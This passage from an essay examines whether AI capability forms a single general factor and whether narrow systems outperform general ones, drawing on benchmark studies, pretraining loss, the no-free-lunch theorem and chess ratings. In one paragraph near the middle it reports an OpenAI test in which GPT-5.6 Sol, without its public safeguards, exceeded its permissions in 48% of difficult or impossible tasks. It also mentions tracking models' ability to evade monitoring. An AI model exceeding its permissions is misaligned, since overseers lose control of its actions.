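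Spearman's critic Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that a strong general factor doesn't need a single cause. Suppose a mind has 100 small, independent skills, and each test draws on a random 60 of them. Any two tests will share about 36 skills, so their scores will correlate at about 0.6 (36/60). Factor analysis would then find a strong general factor even though there is no general ability. Van der Maas and colleagues suggested another mechanism in 2006, in which developing one ability helps develop others. For example, reading enlarges a child's vocabulary, and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier.

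A general factor in AI systems' test scores may reflect their developers' resources rather than a single ability. A company that can afford more computing power, more data and better engineers will probably produce a model that is better at nearly everything, even if the model handles each kind of problem separately. National statistics would similarly yield a general factor, because rich countries tend to have both more dentists and better roads.

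### Factor studies of language models

David Ilić looked for a general factor in language models in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (2023). He used two datasets, one of 1,232 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of benchmark results, and one of 88 models that had taken a set of language tests called GLUE. A single factor accounted for 85% of the variation in performance, about twice the usual share in people. Models' scores on this factor had a correlation of 0.49 with their size.

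In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), Ilić and the psychologist Gilles Gignac analyzed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. They again found positive correlations and a strong general factor, along with a narrower factor for knowledge, reading and writing. Larger models did better on both factors, with diminishing returns. They left open whether the general factor reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning how much the models have learned.

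Burnell and colleagues came to a different conclusion in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023). They analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found that three factors explained the scores better than one: reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling. The factors also varied differently with a model's size and with training to follow instructions.

*Observational Scaling Laws* (2024), by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, suggests how to reconcile these results. They applied principal component analysis to the scores of roughly 100 publicly available models. This method, a relative of factor analysis, finds the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variation. The first sum captured nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together captured about 97%. They interpreted the first as general ability, and the next two as mostly reasoning and programming.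 So language models may well have one strong common dimension and a few weaker ones, as people do. Within a family of models built in the same way, each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training raised general ability by about the same amount.

A later study by Kipnis and colleagues, *metabench* (2025), used results from more than 5,000 models on six benchmarks totaling 28,632 questions. Fewer than 3% of the questions were enough to reconstruct a model's total score with a typical error of about 0.6 percentage points. A single factor correlated at 0.94 with the total score.

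These percentages probably exaggerate how unified the models' abilities are. The general factor's share depends on which models are tested, and leaderboards include everything from small hobby projects to huge commercial models. Mixing schoolchildren of all ages would inflate the human figure in the same way, because the older ones would do better at everything. Leaderboards also contain many variants of the same few models, and most of the benchmarks are written questions in English. These studies provide little evidence about the agents of 2026, which spend hours writing software or operating a computer.

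Even so, a strong general factor partly solves the problem of choosing weights, which Legg and Hutter's formula failed to solve. Suppose two researchers each build an index by averaging ten tests, with no test in common. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.6, the two indexes will correlate at 0.94, so the researchers will rank models in nearly the same order. If the tests correlate at only 0.1, the indexes will correlate at 0.53, and the rankings will depend heavily on the choice of tests. Leike and Hutter reversed rankings by inventing environments that rewarded whatever they liked. But on the tests people actually use, a model that is better at one thing is usually better at the others too, so the choice of weights affects the rankings much less.

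### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Any single benchmark stops being useful once models get good at it. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic subjects. Random guessing would score 25%. GPT-2 scored 32.4%, GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 scored 86.4%, and in 2025 GPT-4.1 scored 90.2%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting their MMLU scores. To compare GPT-2 with a model from 2026, researchers have to link old tests to new ones.

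Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, does this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and colleagues, who borrowed it from educational testing, where it is known as item response theory. They give each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D. They also give each benchmark a slope, a, for how sharply scores rise as capability increases. The expected score is:

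score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Suppose the slope is always 1. Model X has taken only an easy benchmark and scored 73%, while model Y has taken only a hard one and scored 50%, so X has the higher raw score. A third model, Z, has taken both and scored 88% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. By the formula, Z is 2 units above the easy benchmark and 1 unit below the hard one, so the hard benchmark is 3 units harder. X is 1 unit above the easy benchmark and Y is 3 units above it, so Y is 2 units ahead of X, although they never took the same test. The online notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explain that any subset of the benchmarks can therefore be enough to estimate a model's score.

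Epoch then scales the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from the AI company Anthropic, gets 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 gets 150. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scores 154, with a margin of error from about 152 to 158. Epoch finds that the best score rose almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two years before, and it dates the change to April 2024. METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, found a smaller acceleration of 40% later in 2024.

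The order of models on this scale is more reliable than the distances between them. Replacing Epoch's formula with a different curve could barely change the ranking but stretch one part of the scale and compress another. That alone could make progress seem to accelerate when it hadn't, or hide a real acceleration. METR's results help because they are measured in hours of human work, which is a real unit, and they point in the same direction.

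The formula also gives each model a single capability, so the index can't test whether there is more than one dimension. Greg Burnham of Epoch looked for others in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025). After general capability, the next largest pattern in the scores separated Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. Models with high "Claudiness" were good at working as agents but relatively weak at vision and mathematics. Burnham couldn't tell from the scores whether the general dimension exists because skills carry over from one task to another or because developers work on all the benchmarks at once. The difference matters for tasks that no developer has trained for, since a high index score should predict good performance on them only if skills carry over.

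### Loss as a measure of intelligence

Epoch's index still depends on someone choosing benchmarks. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed *pretraining loss* as a shared measure that needs only a body of text. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss is how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, before any later training.

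*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates how to calculate a language model's loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". The natural logarithm of that probability, without its minus sign, is 1.39 for a probability of 1/4 and 0.69 for a probability of 1/2. The loss is the average of these values over every token (a word or part of one) in the text. It is also called log-perplexity, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss.

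*Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains that a good predictor is also a good compressor. If a sender and a receiver have the same model, the sender can use short codes for words the model rates as likely and longer codes for unlikely ones. A word with a probability of 1/2 needs 1 bit, one with a probability of 1/4 needs 2, and one with a probability of 1/1,000 needs about 10. Standard coding methods come within a couple of bits of the minimum total for a long text. Pretraining therefore teaches a model to compress text into as few bits as possible.

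Compression can require a lot of understanding. A model can predict that "the" often comes after "of" from grammar alone, but to predict the last line of a worked physics problem, it has to get the answer right. Legg and Hutter's measure uses a similar idea, since their K is the length of the shortest possible description of an environment. Pachocki argues that modern AI's many techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a compressor on an enormous amount of data.

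OpenAI published results for 13 of its models on a fixed set of code from its own software. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. If these losses are averages per token, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, GPT-4 40%, and the model that produced the mathematics results 47%. Small differences in loss can evidently accompany very large differences in what a model can do.

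Loss has also begun to fall faster. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that it fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast. But *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. GPT-5.2 was far more capable, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years must have come from something that loss doesn't measure.

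### Anthropic's reply

Pachocki proposed that AI companies adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they could better understand and monitor what their models do. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan welcomed the data, published Anthropic's own loss curve in return, and called loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

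The most important is that loss misses *reinforcement learning*, the later stage of training that rewards a model for getting good results. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI. These are the figures as Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports them:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (approximate) | Capability score |
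|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but their capability scores are 15.5 points apart. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason at length before answering. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so a limit at a loss of 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses, but they score 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a minimum for a model's abilities but not a maximum.

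A limit on loss would have other drawbacks. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese-language summary of the reply, Kaplan argues that developers can shift the loss by changing how they train a model or format the evaluation text. He also fears that a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous than the pretraining it replaced. Outsiders cannot compare losses directly between companies, because each company uses its own data and units, so they can compare only the shapes of the curves.

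Kaplan would instead track a capability score such as the ECI, a model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, with outside auditors inside the companies checking the results. Kaplan disagrees with Pachocki less than Faisal's account suggests, since Pachocki had also proposed using loss together with other measurements. Kaplan's proposal isn't an argument against a single scale of ability either, because his best evidence that loss is incomplete is a different single number, and the comparison works only if that number is a better guide to what models can do. The online notes *Epoch AI* say that most of the benchmarks behind Anthropic's version are internal, which makes it hard for outsiders to check.

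Loss has advantages over benchmarks because it doesn't stop at 100% and nobody needs to write new questions as models improve. It is probably also a better guide than computing power, which regulators and forecasters have often used as a stand-in for capability. A METR researcher who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally in comments quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, preferred perplexity because much of the recent speed-up in AI research comes from using computing power more efficiently. In an example from Anthropic, most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, far below what outsiders had assumed, according to Faisal.

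### How much progress does loss miss?

Critics of Pachocki's proposal said that models would keep getting more capable even if their loss stayed the same. Ivanov estimated the size of this gain in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, using 19 *open-weight* reasoning models. Anyone can download these models, so Ivanov could measure the perplexity of each one's pretrained version directly. The models were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and had between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns.

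Ivanov fitted a straight-line formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its log-perplexity and release date. The score rose by 6.9 points a year with perplexity held fixed. That is 52% (margin of error 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open-weight models improved over the same period. If the same were true of the leading companies' models, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

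Ivanov acknowledges that this condition may not hold. The data cover only 19 models, and none of them is a company's unreleased frontier model. Under a limit, companies that couldn't improve pretraining would also put more money into everything else, so progress at fixed perplexity might be faster than it was when nobody had a reason to avoid better pretraining. Ivanov also gives a humorous example of how a developer might cheat. A model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives some real text a probability of zero, but it could be arbitrarily capable.

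The study also addresses a criticism of OpenAI's data. The philosopher Toby Ord had suggested that the steep fall in 2026 might be an artefact of measuring loss on code. Recent models train on more code, which could make them look better at prediction in general than they are. Ivanov measured perplexity on web pages, code and a miscellaneous collection, all written after the models' training data ended, and the choice of text made little difference. This makes OpenAI's use of code a less likely explanation for the fall, though it doesn't settle what happened inside OpenAI's models.

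Loss and date together account for 90% of the variation in ECI scores in Ivanov's sample. This is good evidence for a common dimension of ability, because how well a model predicts ordinary text, with no exam questions involved, tracks an index built from dozens of exams. Much of the variation that loss doesn't explain correlates with release date, presumably because developers keep getting better at the later stages of training.

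Average performance is easier to forecast than any particular ability. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that on some tasks models do no better than chance until their loss falls below a threshold, and then start to improve. Researchers therefore can't tell from models above the threshold which abilities will appear below it. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky said of OpenAI's chart that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

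### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel think it is a mistake to look for a single scale of intelligence. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, they call an intelligence "familiar" if it has the mix of strengths and weaknesses we expect from people, and "strange" if it doesn't. They expect AI to be strange. A strange intelligence may be superhuman in one area and worse than a child in another. Even within one area, it may combine brilliant insights with mistakes that hardly any person would make.

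They don't deny that some systems are more general than others, but they object to measuring general ability with a single number. The problem is again how to choose the weights, since for any index there will always be another, about equally plausible, that gives a very different score. They also reject IQ tests as a measure of AI. Skill at IQ puzzles may go with a wider set of abilities in people, but that doesn't show that it does in AI. An above-average IQ score shows only that a language model can do IQ puzzles.

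The point about IQ seems right, and it applies to every general factor. A factor describes how abilities vary together within one population, so researchers who want to use one for AI have to find it again in AI systems. They have done so, and the correlations are strong. When most tests correlate strongly, most reasonable indexes will agree about which of two models is better if the gap between them is large. This weakens Chilson and Schwitzgebel's other argument, that equally plausible indexes could give very different results, though that remains possible in principle. We have no such data for Kelly's comparison of an octopus with a parrot, because no one has given thousands of octopuses and parrots the same set of tests.

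Benchmarks stop agreeing when the gap between models is small, and those are often the comparisons people care about most. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) scored the model on two indexes on the day OpenAI released it. Astra scored 61 on the company's Intelligence Index, the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 5 points less than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On the Coding Agent Index, Astra beat Sol by 2 points while using a third as many tokens. The release led OpenAI's president to talk of an "AGI era", although the Intelligence Index showed no improvement over Sol.

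Astra's results on individual tests are strange by human standards. OpenAI reported that it scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because one test may be harder than the other. But very few people could solve even one of the mathematics problems, while millions of office workers operate computers all day.

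A general factor can also completely miss a weakness that all the models share, because abilities that don't vary between models have no effect on the correlations. Both models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested scored zero for storing long-term memories. A factor analysis of a thousand models with that same gap could give one of them an excellent score without revealing the gap. The factor ranks models against each other, so it can't show by itself how close any of them is to doing everything a person can.

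A single score therefore predicts fairly well which of two models from different years will do better on a new written test, and it is good enough to track the field's progress. It is much less reliable for choosing between this month's leading models, and it can't show which jobs a model will fail at. It may not reveal much about how a model behaves either. OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed its permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI adds for the public, did so 48% of the time, while Astra, which has the same Intelligence Index score, never did.

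## Is there a mathematical reason for narrow systems to win?

Defenders of the objection's second premise, that a narrow system beats a general one at any given task, often back it with mathematics. Chollet appeals to the no-free-lunch theorem in his 2017 essay, and Goldfeder and colleagues return to it several times. We can learn almost nothing about narrow and general systems from the theorem. An argument from limited resources is much better, but it applies only when both systems have the same budget.

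### The no-free-lunch theorem

The theorem is about searching for a point where a function has a good value, when the only way to learn the value at a point is to look there. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that any two search methods do equally well on average across all possible functions.

A tiny case shows why. Three boxes stand in a row, each containing a 0 or a 1, and the searcher wants to find a 1 in as few looks as possible. There are eight ways to fill the boxes:

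| Contents, left to right | Looks needed from the left | Looks needed from the right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | never | never |
| 0 0 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0 1 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 1 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 0 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 0 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 1 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 1 1 | 1 | 1 |

From either end, the searcher finds a 1 after one look in four of the eight cases, after two looks in two, after three in one, and never in the remaining case. Every other order gives the same counts, even if the searcher chooses the next box according to what the last one contained. This is because, whatever the searcher has seen so far, any unopened box contains a 1 in exactly half of the fillings still possible.

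Wolpert and Macready's version covers any finite set of points and values. For any two methods a₁ and a₂ and any number of looks m,

Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂), summed over every function f

where d is the list of values that the method finds. One odd consequence is that, averaged over all functions, someone looking for the highest point does just as well by walking downhill as by walking uphill. The theorem counts only looks at new points, so it ignores how long a method takes to decide where to look.

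Now suppose we know that the numbers never decrease from left to right. Only 000, 001, 011 and 111 remain, and three of those contain a 1. Starting from the right always finds a 1 in one look, while starting from the left takes two looks on average. But on the four fillings that contain a 1 and don't follow this order, starting from the right takes two looks on average and starting from the left takes 1.25. Wolpert and Macready describe a successful method as "aligned" with the problems it is likely to be used on.

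A method therefore needs assumptions that fit its problems. Wolpert and Macready accept that nobody in practice faces all possible functions with equal probability, but they warn that the user still has to know what structure the problems have and pick a method that matches it. For example, if we know that the numbers in the boxes are in order but not whether they rise or fall, we have no reason to prefer one end.

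None of this favours narrow systems. Averaged over all functions, a chess specialist ties with a general learner, because every method ties with every other. Specialisation has an advantage only if the problems people face call for conflicting assumptions, and the theorem doesn't establish whether they do. For example, if the numbers never decreased from left to right in any row of boxes people came across, a single searcher who always started from the right would be the best at all of them.

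### What real problems have in common

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) found experimentally that real problems share a structure to a surprising extent. They used the same notion of complexity as Legg and Hutter, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. Almost all possible datasets are incompressible noise, from which no method can learn, but real datasets compress well. A method that prefers simple explanations therefore has an advantage on many of them.

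Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on adverts, turned each row into a small image with one pixel per column, and gave the images to convolutional networks, which are designed for photographs. The design is based on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related, which was meaningless here. The networks still predicted well, and a preference for simple rules was enough to explain most of their success. GPT-3 shows the same preference, giving exponentially higher probabilities to number sequences that come from shorter formulas. Even untrained language models, whose settings are random, favour simple sequences.

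A program can choose the right method for each problem by trying many and keeping the one that does best on examples it has set aside, although people sometimes read the theorem as proof that a human expert must choose. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that with 100 million candidate methods and 20,000 such examples, the chosen method's score on those examples will almost certainly be within 3.4 percentage points of its score on new data. They conclude that the theorems are "not directly" relevant to building real models.

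They are right about the theorems, but their experiments give only limited support to general systems. A network designed for photographs that beats chance on airline data may still lose to a method designed for tables. A developer who trains one copy of a network on photographs and another on tables has used a general *method* to make two narrow *systems*.

### The same budget

Goldfeder and colleagues put their argument from limited resources in an extreme form, in which a system divides its energy among infinitely many tasks and has almost nothing to spend on each. Nobody is trying to build a machine for infinitely many tasks, but there is an exact version of the argument for any number. Fix a budget B of computing power, data and memory, and imagine a list of every system that anyone could build with it. A general system g with that budget is on the list, so for any task T,

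score of g on T ≤ the highest score on T of any system with budget B

This is true by definition, so it doesn't show how large the difference is or whether the highest scorer is narrow. If the best possible system for T is also good at a thousand other things, the two sides are equal. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that a general language model that predicts a mixture of tasks as well as possible also matches every specialist on each task in the mixture. No real model is that good, but the theorem shows that breadth alone doesn't put a system at a disadvantage.

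General systems are at a disadvantage when their storage is limited. *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) explains that related tasks can reuse the same stored information, while weakly related tasks have to compete for space. Suppose a model can store 8 bits and each of two tasks needs 6. If 4 of those bits are useful for both, the model needs 6 + 6 − 4 = 8 bits and does both perfectly. If only 1 bit is useful for both, the model needs 11 bits, so it can't do both perfectly. A model that could store 11 bits would do both perfectly.

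The disadvantage of generality is clear in video games, because one game's rules are of little use in another. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) compares networks that predict what will happen next in an Atari game. At the same size, one network for 26 games made larger errors than networks that each learned a single game. Specialised language models can have an advantage too. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026), a study of medical language models, describes earlier research in which specialised models beat general ones at every size for a given amount of computing power. The advantage grew with size, although the researchers had expected it to shrink.

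So the inequality does describe something real, but there are three common situations in which it predicts little.

In the first, the budgets are different. A company that builds a system for a thousand tasks can charge a thousand kinds of customer for it, so it can spend far more than the maker of any one specialist. The inequality doesn't cover a comparison between a billion-dollar general system and a million-dollar narrow one. In the Atari study, the single-game networks eventually got worse as they grew, because they began to memorise their limited data. The 26-game network kept improving or at least held steady, so it could make use of a larger budget when the specialists couldn't.

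Still, *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) points out that general models can improve with size without closing the gap to a specialist whose design suits its data. To find out whether the gap closes, researchers would have to enlarge both kinds of system together and measure the gap at each size. The paper's search found no study that did this with a language-based model and a well-matched specialist, so neither side has such evidence.

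The second situation is *transfer*, where training on one task improves performance on another. The best training for T may then include a lot of training on other tasks.

In the third, nobody can separate the task from the rest of the world. In chess, the rules and the position contain everything that matters for choosing a move. Answering customers' complaints also counts as one task, but the next complaint might involve a contract, a faulty boiler or a bereavement. The best system for this supposedly narrow task would have to know about most of ordinary life, so it would be a general system.

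### When other tasks help, and when they hurt

Transfer can also be negative, as Goldfeder and colleagues point out. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 indicates that positive and negative transfer are both common in large models, and that which one occurs depends on the tasks.

In *A helps B while B hurts A*, Siboni and Rostami (2026) measured this in 751 runs of fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. They wrote eight types of exercise from one set of neuroscience papers, used 6,000 training examples in every run, and tested each model on a type it hadn't been trained on. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on definitions instead of an average exercise raised its accuracy on multi-step questions by 5.3 percentage points. Adding multi-step questions to the training lowered its accuracy on definitions by 1.9 points.

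One harmful type of exercise could make the whole training mixture less effective. The untrained model answered 20% of multi-step questions correctly, and training on all seven other types of exercise raised this only to 22%. When Siboni and Rostami dropped three types, including the most harmful one, in which the model criticised a study's methods, accuracy rose to 34%. This is strong evidence against adding tasks indiscriminately, but it isn't evidence for training on a single task, because the best mixture still included four types.

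Languages allow a larger test, since researchers can treat each language as a task. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) reports 774 training experiments on models with up to 8 billion parameters. Some models learned two languages in equal parts. If the second language neither helped nor hurt, such a model would need twice as much text as a single-language model to get equally good at the first. The estimated average was 2.23 times as much text for pairs of languages that share a script, and 2.39 times for other pairs. In most pairs, therefore, learning the second language slightly hindered learning the first, although close relatives such as Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese helped each other.

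The case for a general model is stronger with many languages. Longpre and colleagues calculate that a developer can quadruple the number of languages, without making the model worse at any of them, by making it 1.4 times as large and training it on 2.74 times as much text. Each language then needs 32% less text of its own. Training compute rises by a factor of 1.4 × 2.74, or about 3.8, so one broad model takes slightly less compute to train than four models that each cover a quarter of the languages. It takes more compute to run, because every answer passes through a larger network. Adding languages also reduced performance less in larger models.

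They also asked how best to build a specialist in one language. Starting from a model already trained on many languages was better for training runs of up to 144 billion tokens. Training from scratch was better beyond 283 billion, and between those sizes the better choice depended on the language. Few specialised subjects have 144 billion tokens of text, which is more than a million books. *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (2026) similarly works out how to divide a fixed amount of computing power between general and specialised training, and the best division gives a substantial share to each. The strongest specialists at language tasks are usually general models with extra training, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that breadth wastes resources.

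Reinforcement learning is where one might expect the most conflict. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares five specialists, each trained by reinforcement learning in one area, with a single model trained in all five areas together. All of them started from the same 4-billion-parameter model:

| Area and test | Specialist in that area | Mixed model |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, AIME 2024 | 77.7 | 81.2 |
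| Maths, AIME 2025 | 70.4 | 73.4 |
| Coding, LiveCodeBench v5 | 65.0 | 63.2 |
| Coding, LiveCodeBench v6 | 58.9 | 56.6 |
| Science, HLE | 6.3 | 7.2 |
| Science, GPQA Diamond | 53.8 | 53.6 |
| Instructions, IFEval | 90.9 | 93.5 |
| Instructions, IFBench | 59.5 | 61.2 |
| Using tools, BFCL v3 | 59.1 | 60.7 |

The mixed model won six of the nine comparisons and lost clearly only at coding. This doesn't contradict the inequality, because the mixed model used about twice as much computing time as the maths specialist. But only about a quarter of its practice problems were in maths, so it probably beat that specialist after practising on fewer of them. Training in each of maths, coding and science improved performance in the other two. However, the mixed model became worse at telling good reasoning from bad when reading its own working. Its average score on a test of this fell from 83 before reinforcement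 learning to 58 after it. The specialists in science and tool use didn't lose this ability.

### Niches and hard planning problems

Goldfeder and colleagues also draw on biology and economics. An animal that can live in many environments has some traits suited to each but never the ideal combination for any one. They argue that natural selection therefore tends to favour specialists, and that markets similarly drive out firms that fall below the standard their customers expect. They predict that buyers will likewise neglect AI models that are too expensive or not accurate enough in the areas they care about.

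The comparison is a good reason to expect specialists to survive, but not to win everywhere. Rats, crows and people are generalists, and they have done very well, particularly where conditions keep changing. An animal is also limited to the energy its body can gather, while a developer can give a general model a thousand times more computing power. Buyers consider value as well as performance. Most people stopped buying dedicated cameras, satellite navigators and music players even though these did their own jobs better than the first smartphones.

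Their argument about planning is more mathematical. Much of what people mean by "do anything" is making plans, and computer scientists have proved that even simple kinds of planning problem are intractable in the worst case, meaning that the time needed to solve them can grow explosively with the size of the problem. An agent that deals with only one kind of environment can exploit the regularities there and avoid the worst cases.

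Regularities make planning feasible, but a system doesn't have to be narrow to exploit them, and being narrow doesn't eliminate the worst cases. Finding the shortest tour through a list of cities is a very narrow task, yet no known fast method always gives the perfect answer. Route-planning programs find good answers for the kinds of map that people actually have. A general agent can do the same once it recognises the type of problem, and failing on the impossible cases doesn't make it worse than the specialists, because they fail on them too.

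### Specialists inside a general model

Many leading language models use a *mixture-of-experts* design, in which many layers contain a set of smaller networks, the "experts", and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Goldfeder and colleagues call this design a "technological acknowledgment" that a single shared network can't do everything well, and say that such models get their best performance from internal specialisation.

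In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tracked which experts three mixture-of-experts models used for questions in nine subject areas, from physics to law. The lists of most-used experts for any two subjects overlapped by about 87% on average. Rather than each subject having its own experts, a "standing committee" handled most of the work in every subject, and the less-used experts supplied specialist knowledge.

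Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, took the 20 text features that best predicted when the router would choose a given expert, and sorted them by topic. If an expert specialized in a single field, all 20 would fall into one group. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b they fell into 11.3 groups on average, against about 16.6 if the features had been assigned at random. Lasy and colleagues suggest that mixing topics is efficient because unrelated topics rarely come up together, so they can share an expert without interfering. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, found that experts divide the work more neatly, but by small operation rather than by subject. For example, one expert closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language.

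Mixture-of-experts models do specialise internally, but little of that specialisation resembles the division between a protein-folding AI and a laundry-folding AI. Herbst and colleagues note that developers adopt the design mainly to save computation. Such a model may use only 2% to 15% of its parameters on any token, so a developer can add a great deal of capacity with little extra computation per answer. This weakens the argument from limited resources, since the added capacity gives a general model more room for unrelated tasks.

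### The bitter lesson

Many AI researchers would answer the case for specialisation with *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by the reinforcement learning pioneer Rich Sutton (2019). Sutton looks back over 70 years of AI and concludes that general methods which make use of more computing power win in the end, "and by a large margin". Researchers kept building in human knowledge of chess, Go, speech or vision. This always helped at first, but simpler methods based on search and learning did better as computers got cheaper.

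Goldfeder and colleagues say they agree with Sutton. They argue that as computing power grows, engineers will need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts their shapes, but the system will still benefit from working only on proteins. The two ideas are compatible because Sutton writes about how people build a system, not how many things the finished system can do. His first example, the machine that beat Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess.

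The essay is still a problem for the argument from limited resources. Sutton thinks researchers kept making the same mistake because they worked as if the available computing power would stay constant, which would have made human knowledge one of the few ways to improve performance. But vastly more computing power became available within a little longer than a typical research project. The fixed-budget inequality also assumes that computing power is constant. It guarantees that the best system anyone could build for a task on this year's budget, whether narrow or general, will at least match every general system with that budget, but not that it will match a general system built two years later, which may have a hundred times as much computing power.

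## Where do narrow systems still beat general ones?

We can't determine mathematically which kind of system will win a particular contest, and the results so far are mixed. Narrow systems are still ahead at chess, predicting the shapes of proteins and forecasting hurricanes. General systems have overtaken them in programming contests, in mathematics and on most tests of medical and financial knowledge. So the objection's second premise, that a narrow system beats a general one at any given task, is false as a universal rule but true for some important tasks.

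### Chess

Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict results. If a player's rating is d points higher than the opponent's, the player's average score per game should be

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. Equal ratings give 0.5, and a lead of 400 points gives 0.91.

Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, rated three general models and Queen, a chess-playing language model of their own. Each played 32 games, four against each of eight chess engines. The ratings use the scale of Lichess, a free chess website:

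| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
| Stockfish, 3,000 positions a move | 2838 |
| Median grandmaster | 2730 |
| Queen | 2697 |
| Stockfish, 1,000 positions a move | 2597 |
| Median FIDE master (two titles below grandmaster) | 2470 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro (Google) | 2201 |
| Stockfish, 100 positions a move | 2085 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol (OpenAI) | 2071 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna (OpenAI) | 1822 |

Stockfish is the leading chess engine, and these versions of it are severely handicapped. In the forum thread *SF18 finally coming* (2026), one user runs Stockfish on an old desktop computer at about 1.28 million positions a second, so 1,000 positions take less than a thousandth of a second. By the Elo formula, Gemini would score about 9 points in 100 games against the version limited to 1,000 positions.

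At full strength, Stockfish 18 is rated between 3553 and 3665 in the Computer Chess Index (2026), depending on how much time it has to calculate. Those ratings come from games between engines, so we can't compare them directly with Gemini's. The newer Stockfish 19 is up to 44 points stronger. Stockfish's serious rivals are also narrow systems. According to *Chessformer* (2026), the engine Leela Chess Zero has beaten it in several online tournaments.

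The general models lost despite having much more computing power for each move. They usually choose a reasonable move, but not reliably enough, since a strong opponent may need only one mistake to win. Bhaskar and colleagues count a move as a mistake if it lowers the player's expected score by at least 10 percentage points. On 1,000 positions from human games, Gemini's first choice was a mistake 11% of the time, compared with 3% for Queen's. At those rates, Gemini would make four or five mistakes in a 40-move game and Queen about one.

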